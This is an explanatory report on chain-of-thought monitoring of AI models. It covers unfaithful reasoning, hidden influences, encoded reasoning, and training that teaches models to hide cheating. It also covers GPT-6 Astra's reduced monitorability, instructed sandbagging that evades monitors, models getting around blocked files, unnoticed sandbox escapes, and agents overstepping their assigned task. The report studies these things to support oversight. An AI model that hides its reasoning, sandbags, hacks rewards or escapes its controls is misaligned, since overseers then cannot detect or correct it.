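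Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain can leave out a hint and still describe the rest of the reasoning correctly. In some models, more than half of the chains that fail the hint test pass other measures of faithfulness. Their point about faithfulness is fair, but an otherwise accurate chain doesn't help a monitor if it omits what the monitor is meant to detect.

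Anthropic tried to fix the problem by training Claude on hard maths and programming so that it would rely more on its reasoning. Claude mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. This makes sense if the training taught Claude to write down what it needed for difficult problems, since it didn't need to write down the hint.

Reading the reasoning still reveals much more than reading the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested open-weight models with misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning acknowledged the hint, the final answer did not. In 11.8% of all the cases where a hint influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it.

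Some behaviours that matter in practice are as simple as following a hint. METR's examples are taking a protected characteristic into account when reviewing a résumé and behaving slightly differently during a test. METR expects that a monitor may be unable to detect such behaviours from the reasoning.

### Editing the reasoning

Researchers can test whether a model depends on its written reasoning by changing the text. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct solutions, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. With Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, this led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths (where its normal accuracy was 86.5%), 22.3% on general exam questions (normally 74.8%) and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning problems (normally 57.9%). The model followed the altered text more often on the sets it found harder.

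The alterations to the school maths changed numbers or operations, while those to the other questions were mostly misleading statements. This could have explained part of the difference, but when Jia and Mu made numerical changes to a harder arithmetic set, 64.5% of the answers were wrong.

Jia and Mu conclude that written reasoning is decorative on easy tasks and starts to matter on hard ones. "Decorative" may be too strong, because the model kept writing after the altered step and could redo the calculation there. If it recovers, it didn't need that particular step, but it may have needed the new ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained to reason, followed the errors less often, and Jia and Mu attribute this to its habit of checking its work. If it does that checking in writing, following fewer errors doesn't show that it depends less on writing.

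An earlier Anthropic study by Lanham and colleagues (2023) also found that models relied heavily on their written reasoning for some tasks and hardly at all for others. On most tasks, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning. This is worrying for monitoring because later models may not need to write out their reasoning for tasks that require it today.

Editing experiments can show that the text affects the answer, but other influences may be at work that never appear in it.

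### Notes that leave out the motive

Suppose Anna is planning a surprise visit to her sister. The journey takes three trains and a ferry, and she can't keep all the connections in her head, so she writes down the times. She doesn't write down that the visit is a surprise, because she can remember that without a note. Someone who finds her notes can tell where she is going and when, but not why.

The surprise may still affect what Anna writes. If she picks an earlier train to arrive while her sister is at work, her notes show the earlier train but not her reason for choosing it. They would reveal more if the surprise took planning. If she had to fit the journey around her sister's shifts, a neighbour with a spare key and the delivery of a cake, she would have to write those times down too, and a reader might guess that she was planning a surprise.

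Bürger and colleagues make the same distinction for models. They define four levels according to what the model needs its chain of thought for:

| Level | What the model needs the text for | Anna's trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | She takes one direct train and needs no notes |
| 1 | The answer, though the monitored factor can enter separately | She works out the timetables, then lets the surprise decide between two routes |
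| 2 | The monitored factor too, but it may only tilt steps about other things | The surprise influences her choice at each connection |
| 3.m | At least m forward passes in a row that are mainly about the factor | She works out the shifts, the key and the cake |

They illustrate the danger with a model that cheats on a programming task. The model may need a long chain of thought to work through the problem and conclude that it can't solve it. After that, it may need no further reasoning to write a program that just returns the answers needed to pass the tests. Its chain of thought would then describe an honest attempt at a hard problem. A monitor could still catch the cheating by reading the program, but not by reading the reasoning that the task required.

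To test whether this happens with real models, Bürger and colleagues gave them difficult classification tasks. In one, Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about a patient. They removed one fact at a time and sampled at least 1,000 chains of thought to measure how much less often the model reached the right diagnosis. They looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving that diagnosis without a chain of thought, so the text couldn't be a justification for an answer it already had.

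The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses in these cases, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never gave either as a reason.

Bürger and colleagues then checked whether the model could have taken these facts into account only at the last moment. They took reasoning written without the fact, inserted the fact after the model had settled on an answer, and asked for the answer again. This reproduced only 7% of the effect of the patient's sex and 14% of the effect of the thyroxine entry. So most of the influence went through the written reasoning, like the surprise that affects which train Anna picks, but the reasoning didn't state that influence.

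The experiment used harmless facts, and the largest model had 31 billion parameters. A fact can also change many answers by tipping close decisions without being a main reason for any of them, so it may be unfair to expect the model to mention it. Still, the experiment shows that a monitor can miss what influenced an answer even when the model needs to write to reach it. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when a factor needs many passes of its own, and they think this was very likely the case in the experiments by Emmons and colleagues. If so, the two sets of results don't conflict.

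Duzan and Cooper Stickland found a similar gap with seven larger reasoning models. In one test, the models had to make a choice, such as which flight to book, and the prompt mentioned in passing that one airline had been criticised for its labour practices. When the prompt instead told the models to act on such a detail and hide that they had done so, the monitor caught 60% to 94% of the changed decisions, depending on the kind of task, because the instruction tended to appear in the reasoning. When the detail was only a passing remark, detection fell by 41 to 46 percentage points in two of the four kinds of task. The g-mean² scores for passing remarks were 0.16, 0.49, 0.18 and 0.81, mostly far below the 0.7 to 0.8 for OpenAI's suite.

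The researchers then made the detail hard to understand without writing. A prompt might include the facts that one company runs the airline under licence, that this company hires another for ground handling, and that the second company had to pay a fine for withholding overtime pay. The actual chains were longer, with 6 links for most models and 15 for two Claude models. The monitor's detection rate in the everyday choices rose from 12% to 51%. So the need to write helped, but the monitor still missed about half of the changed choices, even though the researchers had told it which detail to look for.

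The gap may arise because, as Anna's notes suggest, a model has to write to discover that the fine concerns the airline, but can then count this against the airline without writing anything more. The gap could also be partly due to the monitor seeing only summaries of the Claude models' reasoning.

How well a monitor works therefore depends on what it has to detect. A model would find it hard to carry out a long plan without writing it down, so the text should help predict what the model will do. The text is less reliable as evidence of why the model does it. This is a serious limitation for detecting harms such as sabotage disguised as an honest mistake, which differs from a real mistake in its motive. METR suggests making deception take more work. A model may be able to lie in one pass, but if investigators question two copies separately, both copies have to tell the same lie.

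### Encoded reasoning

Anna's notes mean what they appear to mean. In encoded reasoning, the text has a second meaning that an ordinary reader misses, as if Anna had listed the trains in an order that reminded her what to buy for dinner. The usual test is to reword the text and see whether the model's accuracy falls, as it should if the model relies on a hidden meaning in the exact wording. Rewording the timetable wouldn't affect Anna's plans, so the test can't detect notes that merely leave something out.

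Paraphrasing experiments have found little sign of encoded reasoning so far. Lanham and colleagues found that the benefit of written reasoning didn't seem to come from its particular phrasing. In a later experiment, researchers had another model paraphrase 10,000 correct maths solutions from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then trained the underlying base model on either the originals or the paraphrases. Accuracy was almost the same in both cases. Training the model to count to 3,000 instead of reasoning gave poor results, so most of the benefit came from the ordinary content of the solutions. This is good evidence about one early model on maths, but newer models may behave differently.

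However, models can learn to encode reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) cites work by Roger and Greenblatt in which researchers trained models to do this. It also cites Mathew and colleagues, who found that badly designed rewards can lead models to hide messages in text without anyone intending it, and that paraphrasing wasn't enough to prevent this.

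A model can also use filler tokens to do hidden work without hiding a message in its text. Baherwani and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a simple arithmetic condition to meet secretly alongside its main task. With filler before the answer, it could meet the condition without becoming less accurate on the main task. They don't claim that this would defeat a monitor in a realistic case, and filler can't support a long serial plan.

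Omission is a more immediate concern than encoded reasoning. In ordinary use, without special training, current models already leave influences on their answers out of their written reasoning. The clearest examples of encoded reasoning come from experiments that set out to produce it or used faulty rewards.

### Training against the monitor

A developer who finds plans to cheat in a model's reasoning may want to penalize the model for them. Suppose a model can't solve a programming task honestly but can pass the tests by cheating. It earns one point for passing and loses one point if a monitor flags its reasoning. It scores 0 if it fails honestly or if it cheats and is flagged, but 1 if it cheats without writing about it. The penalty can therefore teach the model to conceal its cheating.

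Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI observed this in practice. According to Duzan and Cooper Stickland's summary, a monitor that read the models' reasoning caught more cheating than one that saw only their actions, but training models against the reasoning monitor led them to obscure their reasoning. A model's need to write out its reasoning gives little protection when the cheating is simple. METR says researchers still need to find out whether this training has the same effect when the behaviour is complex enough to require a chain of thought.

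Guan and colleagues say that OpenAI therefore aims to avoid strong direct training pressure on the reasoning. Indirect pressure can have a similar effect. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give answers that look good may also change its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues also warn that if a developer uses a monitor to find tasks that reward cheating, repairs them and trains again, the tasks that still reward cheating may be those where the monitor missed it. Over several training runs, this could favour models whose reasoning reveals less.

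Rewarding short reasoning can also remove useful information, even if nobody is trying to hide anything. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) explains that training for correct answers preserves the information needed for the task, which may not include the information a monitor needs. If Anna had to shorten her notes, she would keep the train times and cross out any remark about the surprise. The paper also reports that further training can restore much of the lost monitorability.

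## Why did GPT-6 Astra's reasoning become harder to monitor?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it announced that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra violated fewer safety and security restrictions than Sol, and that OpenAI saw no evidence of encoded reasoning.

After the announcement, some critics blamed a change in the network's design, while OpenAI pointed mainly to training. If the critics are right, the old architecture protected monitoring and the new one removed some of that protection. But if training was the main cause, the protection was weaker than it seemed, because training alone could reduce it.

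### Shorter chains with less in them

OpenAI tested Astra with an updated version of the suite from *Monitoring Monitorability*. The monitor saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answers, or everything. At most lengths, Astra scored lower than Sol when the monitor saw only the chain of thought or everything. Astra scored higher when the monitor saw only the actions and final answers.

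Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor mostly because Astra writes less. At the same effort setting, its chains were much shorter than Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty, and they tended to omit or soften the evidence a monitor needs. When OpenAI compared long chains of equal length, the gap largely closed in three of the test environments but remained in two. One of these two consists of health questions where the prompt includes a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain seemed unrelated to it.

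The higher score on actions is only partly an improvement. In two environments, Astra's final answers were more open about what had influenced them. In a third, the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra was worse than Sol at hiding a forbidden act, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra was less willing to hide it.

### Tests that ask the model to hide

OpenAI also ran tests in which it told the models to misbehave and avoid detection. In one, it asked them to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Both models did worse, with accuracy falling from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitor then read the models' reasoning on the questions they had got wrong on purpose. When the instructions said to evade detection, the monitor still caught nearly all of Sol's sandbagging but less than 11% of Astra's.

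Telling Astra that someone was reading its reasoning, without asking it to hide anything, made little difference on those questions. It mattered more in a test where OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy computer system. A monitor that saw only the reasoning caught every successful attack when the prompt didn't mention a monitor. When the prompt mentioned one, Astra wrote much less and the monitor missed some of the attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught them all.

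Longer reasoning was harder to conceal. OpenAI gave Astra programming work and a secret maths problem to solve on the side. It chose problems that take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve them, but a monitor with access to the full record detected the side task every time. This is the main evidence for OpenAI's view that the danger is largely limited to misbehaviour that needs little written reasoning.

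In one of the alignment tests where Astra did better, OpenAI replayed 54,218 programming tasks from its own staff with each model and counted serious misbehaviour. Astra got 34 flags and Sol 73. But OpenAI judged misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, so a model that reveals less there could get fewer flags without behaving better.

Tests that count actions avoid this problem. In one, the models ran into a warning or a blocked file while working, and Astra tried to get around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. But Astra also wrote that it suspected it was in a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task where either model voiced this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Astra probably does behave better than Sol, but it is hard to say by how much.

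### Writing to order

The sandbagging result depends on CoT controllability, which is how often a model follows instructions about the form or content of its chain of thought. Examples include using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words relevant to the problem. A model that can't follow such instructions presumably can't keep words that would reveal sandbagging out of its reasoning either.

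In March 2026 OpenAI published controllability scores for 13 reasoning models, ranging from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models understood the instructions and often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking them, but kept doing so. OpenAI called this good news for monitoring.

Six months later the news was worse. Long chains are harder to control than short ones, so OpenAI compared chains of similar length. Among those of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. The rise appeared in all three sets of questions and with all eight kinds of instruction. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found a similar change with its own tests:

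| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions followed, chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Instructions followed (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| No-CoT time horizon in maths (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The last row is related to the other two. In one of OpenAI's examples, the models had to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about anything except the question. In their reasoning, GPT-5.5 and Sol discussed the odd instruction and then mentioned the likely answer. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. It could write about something unrelated in its chain of thought because it didn't need the chain to find the answer.

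Part of what looks like control over the chain of thought is therefore just the ability to reason without writing the steps down. OpenAI found that both abilities rose together in Astra, but a model can have one without the other. Astra also alternated upper and lower case throughout a physics calculation, which takes real control because the model still wrote the calculation out.

AISI also found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than Sol, with more unclear phrases, though its reasoning was still mostly understandable. AISI had limited time and didn't test whether Astra could actually get past a monitor. It also noted that its estimate of the time horizon could be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training.

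### What is known about the design

Just before the release, the technology news site The Information reported that a secret technique behind Astra had raised security concerns. According to Marcus's summary of the report in *Red Alert* (2026), the technique makes less of a model's thinking visible. Later accounts describe Astra as a looped transformer. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) also cites reports that OpenAI deliberately limited what people could see to make the model more capable. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

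Greenblatt wrote on X that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head", which he found extremely concerning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". TNW points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which warned that chain-of-thought monitoring could be fragile and asked developers to test for it.

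OpenAI has confirmed the drop in monitorability, the rise in controllability and Astra's greater ability to work without written reasoning. It has said less about the architecture, but it is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain why Astra's controllability differs from that of earlier models. That statement doesn't cover how much Astra can do without written reasoning, which extra loops would be expected to increase.

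Another claim, attributed to Pachocki, is that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. It doesn't appear in the essay he published three days after the release, and outsiders can't check it because the designs of both models are secret. If it is right, Astra is no deeper than the trend in open models would predict, since their depth has been doubling every three to four years and GPT-4 came out three and a half years before Astra. But the claim doesn't rule out loops, because a network with as many layers as GPT-4 that ran all of them twice would be exactly twice as deep.

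### Do loops make a model harder to monitor?

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested this in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, using models whose design is public. They ran the reasoning versions of the two Ouro models described earlier with six and eight loops through the layers instead of the usual four. Nothing else about the models changed, so any difference had to come from the added loops.

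In five of the eight tasks, the prompt contained the user's guess at the answer, which was always right. In the other three, it contained a condition the model should take into account. The monitor had to tell from the chain of thought whether the model had relied on this information. As in OpenAI's intervention tests, the score accounted for answers the model would have got right anyway. There were also two stress tests, in which the prompt told the model to hide what it relied on or to evade a monitor.

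In the stress tests, more loops lowered the scores on three tasks. These are the results for the smaller model, with 1.4 billion parameters, when told to hide what it relied on:

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The scores hardly changed on the other five tasks. The declines didn't seem to come from the questions becoming easier for the model. Accuracy was about the same with four loops as with eight on most tasks, and changes in accuracy correlated only weakly with changes in monitorability (−0.13). In some examples with more loops, the model treated the user's guess as a separate check on its work or didn't mention it.

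Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth, and found no evidence that the looped models were harder to monitor in general. This comparison is less reliable because the models also differed in their training data and in many other ways.

The study gives the critics limited support. Loops can lower monitorability on some tasks when a model is trying to hide something. But the Ouro models are far smaller than Astra, the logic set had only 50 questions, and eight loops is twice the number the models normally use. A company that trained a large model to make good use of its loops might see a bigger effect or none at all.

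Two months after the release, OpenAI attributed a larger role to architecture. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and data written by other models affect two proxies for monitorability: how much a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control its chain of thought. Better pretraining and "some architectural changes" improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and model-written data could increase a model's control over its chain of thought.

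This is consistent with OpenAI's September statement, which was only about controllability. But it also means the critics are partly right, because a change of design can reduce how much a model needs to write.

### Perplexity

The same study connects the ability to do without writing to perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

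where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives the right token a probability of 1/2 at one position and 1/8 at the next, the typical (geometric mean) probability is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. The model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

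Pretraining, the long first phase of training, aims to lower a model's perplexity when predicting existing text. The model must make each prediction in a single forward pass. Suppose a web page gives a maths problem and then the answer, with no working. A model that can solve the problem in one pass will predict the answer better than one that can't, so training favours whatever internal computation makes that possible. From this point of view, the ability to reason without writing is an expected result of improving pretraining.

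draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that this happens in practice. The post, on the forum LessWrong, reports a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models, which have only been through pretraining, and what the finished models can do without a chain of thought. It asks every leading company to publish this relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done.

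This correlation can't fully separate the causes, because models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer and larger, and may have better designs. Loops could also lower perplexity by letting the network compute more before each prediction, in which case the pretraining and architecture explanations would describe the same improvement. draganover argues that a design such as Astra's reported loops can increase no-CoT ability beyond what pretraining explains.

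AISI's figure for maths rose more than eightfold between Sol and Astra, whereas the horizon had previously been doubling about once a year. Gradual progress in pretraining would not produce such a jump between two successive models, so either Astra's pretraining was an unusually big step forward or something else helped.

### Reinforcement learning and model-written text

Pretraining is a weaker explanation for Astra's control over the reasoning it does write. OpenAI found that this control increased especially during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. OpenAI was still investigating why when it released Astra.

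Pachocki (2026) offers one explanation in *An Alien Mind*. When OpenAI built its first reasoning model, o1-preview, the chain of thought was separate from what the user saw, so OpenAI could supervise the answers without supervising the chain of thought. Newer models reason in between sending messages to people, sending messages to other AI systems and using tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, so the boundary between supervised text and private reasoning has blurred. A model that learns to choose its words carefully in its messages may start to do so in its reasoning.

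He gives two more reasons why OpenAI can rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring. Models are getting better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining makes them much smarter without any written reasoning. He does not list loops as a reason.

OpenAI found that training on model-written data can raise controllability, possibly for a different reason. Developers increasingly train on text that earlier models produced, and some of that text may consist of reasoning. One guess is that a model trained on many chains of thought might learn to write them to order, as it would a letter or a poem. How much this data contributed to Astra's controllability is unknown.

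### Accidental grading

OpenAI tries not to grade the chain of thought, because doing so can teach a model to conceal its cheating. However, it has disclosed that it graded the chain of thought by mistake in some training runs. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 and two smaller models, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

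Redwood Research examined this investigation in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports a more direct test. Google studied a small training run, not used for any product, in which the grader could see the model's thoughts. Over the run, the share of reward hacks (cases of cheating to get a higher score) that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. In a similar run where the grader couldn't see the thoughts, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start.

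So grading can cause the kind of silence that worries people, but OpenAI is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct grading of Astra's chain. Small mistakes and indirect pressure remain possible, but accidental grading has the least evidence of all the proposed causes.

Better pretraining probably explains much of Astra's ability to reason without writing out its steps. Loops may have added to that ability, but only OpenAI can measure how much, by training two models that differ only in whether they use loops. Reinforcement learning probably explains much of Astra's control over what it writes.

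### OpenAI and its critics

OpenAI warns in its system card that if later models become harder to monitor at the same rate, it would probably soon lose much of its confidence that its present monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. But it regards a model's alignment as the main safeguard and monitoring as an additional one, and Astra did better than Sol on most alignment tests. It also stresses that most of the worrying results come from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitor.

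Monitors that see actions also did much better than those that read only the reasoning. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, almost nothing got past a sensitive monitor with the full record. The exception is sandbagging, where a deliberate mistake looks the same as an honest one. The first layer of OpenAI's deployed monitoring system caught almost none of the sandbagging on the dangerous-knowledge questions by either Astra or Sol, so the weakness isn't new.

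*Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on LessWrong, generally praises OpenAI's statements but argues that they downplay the loss of monitorability, or the uncertainty about how much remains. Marcus goes further, writing that the new techniques may make monitoring difficult or impossible. He adds that better monitoring might have prevented an incident in which OpenAI's agents acted outside their assigned task and affected Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sheffield and colleagues claim only that some architectural changes could greatly reduce monitorability.

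Pachocki's own essay could support the critics. He writes that there is no satisfactory theory of how alignment training carries over to new situations, so being able to check the results is arguably even more important than the training itself. OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking them has been chain-of-thought monitoring. If so, alignment and monitoring aren't independent safeguards, because when monitoring gets worse, OpenAI has less reason to trust its evidence that the model is aligned.

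Pachocki accepts much of this. He expects progress in AI to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring, and he thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He and his critics therefore disagree more about what causes the danger than about the danger itself. If the cause is a particular design, OpenAI could drop it, but the three causes Pachocki gives are harder to avoid because they come with making models more capable and useful.

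### Other models, other companies

Evidence from other developers favours the broader explanation, at least for controllability. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its chain of thought better than any current model, and Gemini models generally do this better than OpenAI's. Nobody noticed when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out because the benchmark didn't exist yet. The low scores of March 2026 therefore never represented the whole industry. If an older Google model had this ability, Astra's design can't be the only way to get it.

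AISI reached a similar conclusion from its tests of unreleased models. On 2 December it published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) with a technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. They found that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May.

*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives figures from the report. Without written working, Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model AISI had tested before could manage problems that would take more than about 6 minutes. Astra is still an outlier on this measure, but controllability has improved more generally. Recent models are better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they still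 have difficulty keeping this up when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. AISI measured this only with explicit instructions and gives no figure for how often it happens in ordinary use.

In another test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. The monitor had access to their actions but not their reasoning. In the sandbox with the weakest protections, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, while earlier models did so in fewer than 15%. The newest model in the report, whose developer AISI doesn't name, did so in 32%. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

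The 45% figure comes from AISI's test of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with safeguards switched off, and it excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. If the model refused equally often in this sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor couldn't read the model's chains of thought, so the test provides no evidence about them. It does show that monitoring actions, which worked well on Astra in OpenAI's tests, is getting harder too.

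GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, did not reverse the trend. Its system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that in some tests the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and that it showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests.

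### What the architecture still protects

Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit the architectural argument to "sufficiently long serial cognition," which they say must pass through the chain of thought. Nothing about Astra contradicts this. When a secret task took thousands of tokens, the monitor detected it. Both OpenAI and AISI also found that the model's control over its chain of thought weakens as the chain gets longer.

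Reasoning now has to be longer before a model needs to write it down. Maths problems that would take a good student 20 minutes used to be well beyond what a model could do without writing, but for Astra they no longer are. Training can increase how much a model can do without writing, even if the network gets no deeper. If Astra really is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, earlier models were working far below the limit set by their architecture, and they wrote out their reasoning largely because they lacked the skill to reason without writing.

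A fixed architecture therefore protects monitorability less than it appeared to in 2025. A company could publish its model's number of layers, add no loops, pass only tokens from one step to the next, and still lose monitorability with each improvement in pretraining. A long enough plan would still have to go through the text, but a limit on depth can't stop a model from choosing how to word it. Astra is much better at controlling its wording than Sol was.

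## What can keep reasoning readable, and what could replace it?

A developer can try to keep a model's reasoning readable by limiting how much hidden computation the design allows, or by training the model to write more informative chains of thought. If that isn't enough, monitors will have to work from the model's internal vectors or from its actions.

### Reporting what a design allows

A week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Redwood Research proposed that AI companies regularly report the opaque serial depth of their models, meaning the longest computation between two points that people can read. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes that never leave the company. A company can drop a hard-to-monitor design more cheaply while it is still a prototype.

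Companies keep their designs secret, so Redwood suggests a check that doesn't require outsiders to see them. A third party would interview employees, who would also have a way to tell it if the company's report was wrong. The company could state its model's depth as a multiple of an open model's, calculated by the same method, because different ways of counting give very different absolute depths for the same model.

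A model's depth doesn't show how well it uses its layers, so Redwood also suggests comparing its scores with and without written reasoning. Suppose a new method raises the overall score by 5 points, and past gains of that size came with a 3-point gain on tests without a chain of thought. If the new method instead brings a 9-point gain on those tests, it has probably strengthened hidden reasoning specifically. This comparison wouldn't flag steady progress along the old trend, which also reduces how much reasoning a model needs to write.

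Under the same proposal, companies would test about every six months whether prompting or fine-tuning can get their models to reason without showing it, and would let outside experts see the full results. They would also publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability.

In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman ask for less about the design and more about the text. They started from 21 possible disclosures and chose five:

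| Indicator | What the company would provide |
|---|---|
| Access | Raw chains of thought and relevant design details, for qualified outsiders |
| Naturalness | A score from 0 to 4 for how easily a person can follow the text |
| Faithfulness | Results of several tests of whether the text reflects the actual reasoning |
| Detection | The share of harmful acts that get past the monitor |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with actions alone |

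Davies and Bearman checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. None of the three reports all five indicators, but each indicator appears in at least one company's reports. The companies use different tests, so outsiders can't compare their results directly. Companies have given an outside group access before, when they let METR read raw chains of thought from internal models for a pilot risk assessment. Anthropic says it would generally try to share design details that are highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns that they could leak.

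Davies and Bearman hope that shared reporting would ease a coordination problem. Most leading developers seem to value monitorability, but each may be unwilling to make sacrifices for it without knowing that its rivals will too. Bad publicity could also deter a company from letting monitorability decline. Astra is a discouraging example, because OpenAI disclosed that the model's monitorability had declined, drew heavy criticism and released it anyway.

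### What OpenAI has promised

In March 2026 OpenAI promised to report CoT controllability alongside monitorability in the system cards of its future leading models, and repeated its commitment not to apply training pressure directly to the chain of thought. The reporting promise has been useful, since much of what outsiders know about Astra's decline comes from its system card.

OpenAI's promises about the decline itself are vaguer. At Astra's release, OpenAI called preserving monitorability "a core goal of the research program". In the system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI says it is looking for ways to reverse the rise in controllability in future training runs but doesn't know whether it will succeed. Pachocki writes that OpenAI will hold back further scaling "as needed". He wants companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory standards, which auditors,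 governments or international bodies could enforce.

None of these statements gives a level of monitorability below which OpenAI wouldn't release a model, so the company could keep all its promises while monitorability continued to fall.

### Would rivals go deeper?

Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms AI safety experts* (2026) reports that several experts were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than that other companies would copy its reported loops and extend them until nobody could follow the models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI doesn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

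Loops are tempting because a developer can add them late. More layers make all of training slower and more expensive, but a looped model can do most of its training with few loops and then run with more, as Huginn did. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent …*, a post on LessWrong, compares the number of loops to a dial that competition could turn up.

It isn't clear that increasing the number of loops would be worthwhile. According to a literature summary that an AI model wrote for the post's author, Huginn's 32 loops are still the most among larger looped models. Loopie, which has 20 billion parameters and is the largest published looped model, uses only two. If a few loops turn out to be most efficient for large models too, companies would lose little by agreeing to a limit.

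Companies also have selfish reasons to keep reasoning readable. They use it to debug their models, and Engels and colleagues point out that cheating on tasks and obedience to malicious instructions hidden in a web page or file often show up only in the chain of thought. OpenAI runs misalignment monitors that read the reasoning whenever Astra uses tools for outside customers, which it says takes significant computing power. It has also said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents in the Hugging Face incident if it had been running. A company gets these benefits whatever its rivals do, so it has more reason to keep reasoning readable than to adopt a safety measure that only helps if everyone adopts it.

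### Could anyone check a shared limit?

An auditor could check a depth limit before training starts, because the measure by Sheffield and colleagues depends only on the planned design and how the company plans to run it. Sheffield and colleagues think current AI models can already calculate reasonable values for the measure from a description of the design. For a looped model, the limit would have to cover the number of loops actually used, since the company can change that number after the audit.

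Outsiders can't do the same by testing the finished model. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes one attempt, in which models had to follow a variable through a series of updates without writing anything down. Astra managed about four times as many updates as GPT-5.6 Sol and seven times as many as GPT-4, although Pachocki had put Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The post presents this result as surprising but inconclusive. Astra may use its layers better or have learned to merge updates. A test like this can help identify what to investigate, but an auditor would need to know the model's design to find the explanation.

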